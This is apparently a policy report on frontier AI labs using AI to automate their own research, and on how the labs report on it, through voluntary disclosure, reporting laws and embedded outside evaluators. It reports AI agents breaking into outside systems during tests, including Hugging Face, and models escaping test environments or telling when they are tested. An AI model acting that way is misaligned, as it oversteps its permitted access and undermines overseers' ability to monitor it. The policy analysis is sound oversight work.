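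Anthropic reported that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering "at any one time in our most-used internal platform," as quoted in International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026). That count leaves out agents on the company's other platforms. People read only about 50 of the agents' transcripts a week, as the previous section described. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for research went to safety. That share depends on what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company could reasonably count it as safety research or as product work. Anthropic expects all these numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

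In October, Anthropic's economists reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that by August interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even in non-technical jobs, reading everything that an employee's agents wrote would take half the working week. The economists also tracked the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. That is better evidence than comparing this year's staff with last year's, since the company might have hired more productive people in between.

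### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the year before. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes the company's broad argument for publishing such progress. OpenAI wrote that transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards is "necessary, but not sufficient", because the public also needs to understand how the best systems are driving research inside companies.

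OpenAI gave limited evidence for its claim to have built an automated research intern. It reported that every category of research activity had increased since the start of the year, and gave a figure of 3.1 workdays of agent labor. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this shows how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. It adds that most of the evidence concerned spending. An agent that needs ten tries to make an experiment work would raise the company's spending without contributing more research than one that succeeds the first time.

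The data that Pachocki published in November are more useful. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Its logarithm, which researchers also call pretraining loss, is

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual token $x_i$, based on the tokens before it. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the actual token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four equally likely options.

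OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by METR staff, used the data to show that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If the logarithm is the natural one, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year. What this implies about self-improvement is a separate question, but nobody outside OpenAI could have asked it before the company released the data.

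Google DeepMind gave a less dramatic account in October, reporting no significant speedup in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of what its models can do had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

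Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to say otherwise a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He was using the loose definition, in which AI helps to build its successors. Both statements could be true if, for instance, AI helped the company release models more often without increasing each year's total improvement. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. An update to the October index would help settle which explanation is right.

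### Meta, SpaceX and Chinese developers

In his July 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He gave no measurements. Meta was more specific about a failure in August 2026, when it disclosed a test in which one of its models had reached beyond its test environment. Musk signed the White House accord on behalf of SpaceX's AI arm and responded favorably to Amodei's proposal for slowing down, but the public did not learn from either step how much of the company's research is done by AI.

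No Chinese company signed the accord, but Chinese developers publish a great deal about their finished models and often release the weights. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report, from December 2024, lists 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the model's full training, a more exact number than American companies usually release. But that figure excludes earlier research and small experiments, where the automation of AI research would show up. Open weights let outsiders study the finished model, but they reveal much less about how much of the development work AI did.

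### Why nobody can rank the companies

Anthropic reports that AI writes over 80% of its code, and Google DeepMind reports that people are involved in 88% of its code changes. One company could truthfully publish both numbers, so they don't show that Anthropic is far more automated than Google DeepMind. Suppose a company makes 100 changes of 100 lines each. AI makes 12 of the changes alone. On each of the other 88, a person gives directions and writes 15 lines, and AI writes 85. AI has then written about 87% of the lines, and people have been involved in 88% of the changes.

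The companies' figures count different things, and each would change if a company drew its categories differently.

| Company | Figure | What it counts | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines of merged code written by Claude | Including scripts and experimental code |
| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work that AI leads | Where the grader draws the line between leading and collaborating |
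| OpenAI | 3.1 | Workdays of agent labor | How much an agent achieves in a workday |
| Google DeepMind | 88% | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | How small a contribution counts |

The perplexity curves are hard to compare between companies, even though they use the same formula, because perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. Repetitive code, for example, is easier to predict than an unusual argument. OpenAI used text from its private codebase, which other companies can't test their models on. Also, Kaplan notes that perplexity doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two companies could therefore report equal perplexity for quite different models.

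Companies could fix some of this without a law. They could give a trusted outside group a fixed set of unpublished text on which to test every company's models. For research automation, they could agree on a sample of job descriptions and have each company's grader rate the same ones. Readers could then see how the graders differ and correct for it. The regular meetings promised in the accord would be a good place to arrange both.

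### What companies leave out

The main objection to voluntary reporting is that the company decides what to omit. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Keeping useful methods from competitors is a legitimate reason to redact, but outsiders can't tell how often redactions made for reasons like this also protect the company from embarrassment.

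Other important facts came out without the company's help. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's models before OpenAI had linked the break-in to its own testing, and journalists revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings. In October, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published several accounts of their own automation, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still called an outside report "a rare look" at how such companies were working toward self-improving AI.

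Outsiders sometimes have to rely on indirect evidence. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examines open positions at leading developers, because companies keep their strategies private but have to advertise their jobs. A posting for a camera software engineer suggests a device with a camera, and an increase in sales jobs suggests where a company expects to grow. The same method could show that a company was hiring people to automate research, but not whether the work had succeeded. It would also miss a company that had automated its research and no longer needed to hire.

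Dave Karpf, who has studied tech executives' manifestos for years, thinks the problem is incentives rather than people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei's own plan would place outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, so that people wouldn't have to rely on company reports alone. He calls this "the key step" for checking that companies keep their promises.

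Defenders of voluntary reporting can reply that the companies have published plenty of unflattering facts. Anthropic disclosed how few of its agents' transcripts people read and how little of its research compute goes to safety, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup. Detailed methods also help critics, who can question Claude's role as a grader only because Anthropic described it. Readers could even learn something about the redactions, because METR had kept the right to say that they had happened and whether its findings depended on them. If the alternative is waiting years for a law, an incomplete record that people can challenge is much better than none.

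This reply works well for what the companies have released so far, but less well for the moment when the figures would matter most. Suppose the share of research that AI leads jumped from 26% to 70% in a few months. Publishing that would invite regulation and show rivals that the company's approach was working, so the company would have strong reasons to delay or to switch to a less alarming measure. Being free to replace measures that are no longer useful would let it make that switch.

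A company could partly bind itself by promising in advance to publish the same figures every quarter and to continue the old series for a year after it introduces a new one. Everyone would then notice a missing figure, though nobody could force the company to publish it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki, who has released some of the most valuable data, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and also wants mandatory safety rules. He evidently does not think voluntary action is enough.

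## The case for reporting required by law

A company that reports voluntarily can stop when the figures become awkward. If a law required the same figures every quarter, it would be an offense to skip a report or file a false one.

A law would also cover companies that have published little about their research automation, such as Meta and SpaceX's AI arm. The least careful company is probably the one whose figures a government most needs and the one least likely to volunteer them. Careful companies could benefit too, because a company that publishes alone informs its rivals and may learn nothing in return. If every developer filed the same report in confidence, none would lose ground to rivals by reporting honestly.

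A law can also penalize companies that fail to report. US federal law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous behavior by a model, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But a company that catches a model sabotaging research during testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone. After the summer's escapes by AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". In September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that companies' commitments to transparency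 "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Biden administration told AI developers to start sending it their safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports on the development of frontier models, large computing clusters, cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous abilities (Insurance Journal, 2024). President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and the department never finalized its rule. Supporters of reporting have wanted a statute ever since, because a new president cannot revoke one alone.

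In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, and the policy writer Dean Ball published a proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed that year, and Ball had opposed it. But they agreed that a company should tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, open its safety cases to outside criticism, and protect whistleblowers. The first measure matters most for self-improvement because it applies before a company releases anything.

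Ball later drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which combined transparency requirements with a three-year "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules. Mandatory disclosure can therefore appeal to people who want little other regulation.

### What existing laws would catch

Suppose a company trains a powerful model, never releases it, and uses it to automate most of its research. Four sets of rules might bring this to a government's attention.

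| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | China (filing rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion |
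| What | Safety framework; risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Safety framework; safety incidents | Risk assessments; serious incidents | Security assessment; details of the algorithm and service |
| To whom | Framework to the public; the rest to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Framework to the public; incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
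| How soon | Internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Incidents within 72 hours | Notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Assessment before launch; algorithm filing within 10 working days after it |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Small fines; suspension of the service |
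| Confidentiality | Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests | Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets; the public sees a list of approved services |

California's law comes closest to covering models that companies use but keep hidden. In force since January 2026, it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and send the state a summary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving officials the means to check them, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's takes effect in January 2027.

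The California summary covers catastrophic risk, though, and doesn't specifically require companies to report how much of their research is automated. If AI's share of a company's research jumped from 26% to 70%, the company would have to mention the increase only if it judged that the increase had made a catastrophe more likely. The incident rules are also narrow. California counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. The Institute for Progress concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

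A reporting requirement based on revenue could also miss a well-funded laboratory that keeps its models for its own research, since it may have almost no revenue. This was roughly the founding plan of Safe Superintelligence, a company started in 2024, which said its first product would be safe superintelligence.

The EU has the largest fines. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for supplying misleading information. Developers that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to consider whether a model can automate AI research. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

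But the Act applies to models on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its research model, and regulators could reply that the model's work is essential because it builds the next product. Until somebody settles the question, the Commission might not see the research model until its successor goes on sale.

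China's rules would not cover AI that a company uses only internally. They govern services offered to the public and expressly exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The required assessments focus on training data and forbidden content, so even a complete filing would reveal little about whether people or AI did the research.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

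Roll Call reported that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the government can get access to the models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article treats the system as licensing in practice because the administration had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

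Outsiders cannot easily tell how the reviews work. The administration finalized the framework in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

Early access lets officials test a real model, which may teach them more than any written report. But thirty days before release is late if the company has already used the model for months to build the next one, and the thirty-day period never begins if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

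### Proposals aimed at automated research

Several proposals would make companies report on automation itself. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers an October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in building new models. The group had published a detailed scheme in August. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) adapts the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, with extra filings when something important happens in between.

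The scheme would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second threshold is based on spending instead of revenue, a developer with no customers would still have to report. Each quarter, the developer would tell the federal government what share of its compute went to autonomous work by AI in each category of research. It could add its own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI's work was worth, but only to supplement figures that an auditor can check.

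The company would also report what fraction of the AI's unsupervised work people reviewed, and whether that review counted as meaningful oversight. To provide meaningful oversight, reviewers must be able to step in before the AI's work enters the wider research process, and must have enough information to judge it. The work must also arrive slowly enough for them to assess, so a reviewer who approves a thousand code changes a day does not meet this standard.

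If automation changed materially between quarterly reports, the company would have to file again within four business days of discovering the change. This rule would cover a sudden jump from 26% to 70%. A rise of four percentage points a month might never count as a material change on any single day, but the next quarterly report would show an increase of 12 points.

The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. Officials would also publish combined figures for the industry. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but not for correcting an honest mistake. The group also promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, which would remove one reason to misreport the numbers. A truthful filing could still lead to an examination or stricter reporting,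 so companies would still have some incentive to misreport.

The Institute for Progress wants much of the same information but would not require all of it by law. It asks companies to voluntarily publish how their use of AI in research is changing, how they divide their compute, how much stronger their internal models are than their public ones, and what is driving their progress. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies already understand most of the general science, so publishing it would not change who is ahead. Under its proposal, Congress would require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks of automated research, any incidents, and the documents that describe how their models should behave. Congress would also protect whistleblowers.

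The two groups therefore disagree about whether the law should require companies to report the figures that would give the earliest warning. Under the institute's plan, a company could legally leave a jump to 70% unreported as long as its risk procedures were in order and nothing had gone wrong. The institute is wary of creating a regulator that someone could misuse, and voluntary publication lets outside researchers study the figures, unlike a confidential filing. But mandatory filing looks safer for a government that may have to act within months.

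*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes less than either. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and Tsinghua University as well as Western institutions. It recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or increases, including risks from agents used only inside the company. Governments could find out more by continuously testing internal models and by interviewing or surveying technical staff.

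The reporting duty should be in place by the time AI agents can reach catastrophic abilities quickly, with little compute or human help. The paper roughly defines this as within about a year, using less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

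Reporting only to a home government may be easier for both the US and China to accept, since neither has to show the other anything. The proposal is a weak warning system, because the company decides whether a risk is serious enough to mention, and "rapidly" sets no deadline. The authors offer the threshold as a non-binding way to communicate, and they warn that most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

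### The bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, three major federal bills had been proposed, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as part of a broad draft bill in June, which authorized fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The version that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July had three duties that would apply to unreleased models. According to the Institute for Progress, a company would have to publish how it reviews risks before using a model internally, send the Commerce Department periodic confidential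 summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Trahan's revised version, from December, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private verification organizations, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. If it keeps the July duties, it would resemble a national version of California's law with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

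Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That gives them a strong reason to hand over evidence, but a company may never need approval if it doesn't release its model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the only one of the three that directly addresses recursive self-improvement. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use, so officials would not have to wait for a report. CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Emergency powers to halt development would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman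 AI researcher in 2027, so the reporting system could start too late to warn of one.

Smaller bills would fill some of the gaps. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes as a direct response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, would have CAISI track how AI systems develop later models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if an internal model, "when unprompted", shows that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. But companies instruct their models to do research, so a lawyer could argue that even a fully automated laboratory had never met the "unprompted" condition.

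### Whistleblowers

Reporting laws depend on someone noticing when a company lies. An official who receives a false figure for compute may be unable to check it, but the employees who run the computers can. Whistleblower laws protect those employees if they come forward.

Suppose 20 employees know a filing is false, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 88%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real colleagues influence one another, but a modest increase in each person's willingness to report can make a false filing much riskier when many employees know about it. Executives who understand this may decide not to submit one.

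Employees can lose a lot by speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would ban retaliation against employees who report security weaknesses, legal violations or dangers to the public. Employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double back pay. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate to pass the bill.

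The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the computing cluster may not qualify. A reporting law would help because California's general labor law protects any employee who tells the government about a legal violation. If it were illegal to report false automation figures, the engineer could tell the government about them with that protection, without showing that they pointed to a catastrophe.

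Whistleblowing becomes a weaker check as AI takes over the work. If only three people understood how a company had produced its figures, and each independently had a 10% chance of reporting a lie, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 27%. Laws that rely on whistleblowers therefore also need to require records that an examiner can read without a whistleblower's help.

### Whether officials could use the reports

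Companies can comply with a reporting law and still tell officials very little. A 200-page safety framework may describe committees and procedures without revealing how much research AI did last month. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, which does not state the prerequisites for its most important duties, including comparable reports and outside audits. If nobody has agreed on how to measure something, requiring companies to report it produces paperwork with little useful information. That is a good reason to begin with compute logs and counts of human review, which companies can measure now, and to leave the vaguer estimates for later.

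The government also needs people who can tell a good answer from an evasive one. Five companies filing quarterly would produce only 20 routine reports a year, which is a manageable number to read, but checking them against company records is much harder. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI $84 million a year and a staff of 184, with a direct line to a senior official, and to let it station some of its people at the companies. The institute considers this a minimum and says managing a response to fully automated research would take far more. The June draft bill would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI.

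Even the larger sum is small compared with what frontier developers spend. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should accept such costs early, because building this capacity takes a long time. Under their approach, taxpayers would bear much more of the cost than companies would. Anthropic's Jack Clark, summarizing the essay in *Import AI 456* (2026), says they recommend that companies first publish information, then report more to an agency, and that auditors come in once both systems exist.

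Rules can also go out of date quickly. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that frontier models are hard to define, since a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models. Automated research would make the problem worse. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10²⁵, and a developer could build it without reaching the threshold. Congress could write the broad categories into law and let a regulator update the thresholds and measurements, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. The group also proposes ending the system after nine years unless Congress renews it.

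The timing of reports is harder to fix. In the scenario from Chan and colleagues, a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks, so a quarterly report would cover about two and a half years' worth. The four-day filings would help only if officials had already decided how to respond to them.

Ball doubts that governments are ready for more than disclosure. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he accepts that society relies mostly on faith in the companies, but opposes safety standards for now because he is skeptical that policymakers could design them well. This objection applies least to reporting, because an official can question a company's figures without yet knowing what a good safety standard would be.

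## The case for outside evaluators working inside the companies

An official questioning a company's figures usually has to start from the company's own report. Even an honest report reflects its author's choices about what to include, and readers can't ask for a record they don't know exists. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can look for what the report left out.

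Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 risk report, which sets out its argument about how dangerous its models are. In the public version, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version it conceded that the speedup could plausibly be more than twofold (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Readers learned of the difference because METR had seen both versions.

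Preparing for outsiders can also reveal problems that a company has missed. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

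Evaluators with this kind of access can choose which records to read. Suppose 1% of the transcripts that a company's monitors passed as harmless actually contain serious misbehavior. An evaluator who reads 300 at random has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) of seeing at least one. If the company picks the 300, a clean result is much weaker evidence. But if only one transcript in 10,000 is bad, the chance of finding one by random reading falls to 3%, so evaluators also need to question staff and follow up on anything odd.

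The usual alternative is to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too little:

- The worst losses of control may happen during internal deployment, long before release.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.
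- Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, so good behavior there may not carry over to real work.

Apollo's business is testing models, and it has taken steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted this argument. The first two reasons are still hard to dispute, because no test of a finished model can show what it did inside the company six months earlier.

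### The comparison with bank supervisors

Supporters of embedding evaluators often point to banking. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners inside the largest national banks. The examiners can demand records and question staff, and the bank cannot remove them. If they find something dangerous, the agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices.

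Access does not guarantee that anyone will act on what evaluators find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they knew about. AI evaluators could fail in the same way, and so far they have none of a bank supervisor's legal powers.

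### Amodei's plan

Embedded evaluators are the first part of a plan that Amodei (2026) published in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable AI agents could take over the entire internet.

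Amodei doesn't want to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other developers.
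2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limit how fast they advance without checks. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In his November summary, this step is about China, and the US keeps its export controls.

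The steps don't have to happen in this order, but the second would be hard to sustain without the first. A company that slows down under an agreement needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too, and it has little reason to trust their public statements.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Such a law would require every frontier developer to grant the access that Anthropic now grants voluntarily.

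Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points but distrusts the strategy behind them. Anthropic hopes to pull its rivals toward safer practices by staying among the leaders, and Mowshowitz objects that this also pushes them to race toward more powerful AI.

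### Who is inside, and where

Anthropic began the first step within weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

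METR's six-person team has desks and computers at Anthropic, and its access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

That is far more than METR had a few weeks earlier. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

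Other companies have let evaluators in for shorter periods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A company could drop out without METR announcing it. Later in the year, one employee of METR and one of the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in October.

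These projects produced useful findings but have ended. None of the other developers appears to have announced access as broad and open-ended as Anthropic's, even though the White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments, but not SpaceX's AI arm or any Chinese developer.

### METR's terms

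Donations fund METR. It received no payment for its assessment of Mythos 5.1, though AI companies give it free use of their models. What it is allowed to see and publish has varied a great deal.

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | Keep everything confidential |
| Mythos 5.1 assessment, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten days of testing | Edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
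| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact anything that was not public |
| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Redact set categories of sensitive information, with no veto |

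METR warned people not to make too much of the early pilots. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

The most important of the newer terms is METR's right to disclose redactions and say whether they affected its findings. Without that right, readers could mistake a censored report for a complete one. In November, METR used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

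Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into one of the sensitive categories. A referee both sides chose in advance could settle disputes without exposing the secrets further.

### The October review

METR's October review showed how an outsider's reading can differ from the company's. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers never intended, posed little risk of catastrophe. It reasoned that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model would very likely have been noticed, and that its safeguards would probably keep less pervasive problems from causing a catastrophe.

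In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

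If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve. A government that read only the shared conclusion, "low risk", would have missed this. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR wrote the review before it had embedded access, so the review was fairly light and relied on the internal report alone. It is therefore better evidence for showing outsiders private documents than for letting them work inside the company. In November, METR drew on extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold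 for automated research.

### Investigating after an incident

Companies can also let outsiders in after something goes wrong. In August, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's models came to break into Hugging Face. Amodei, who runs a rival company, linked to it in his September essay and urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to them. An internal report would probably have had less influence on OpenAI's competitors.

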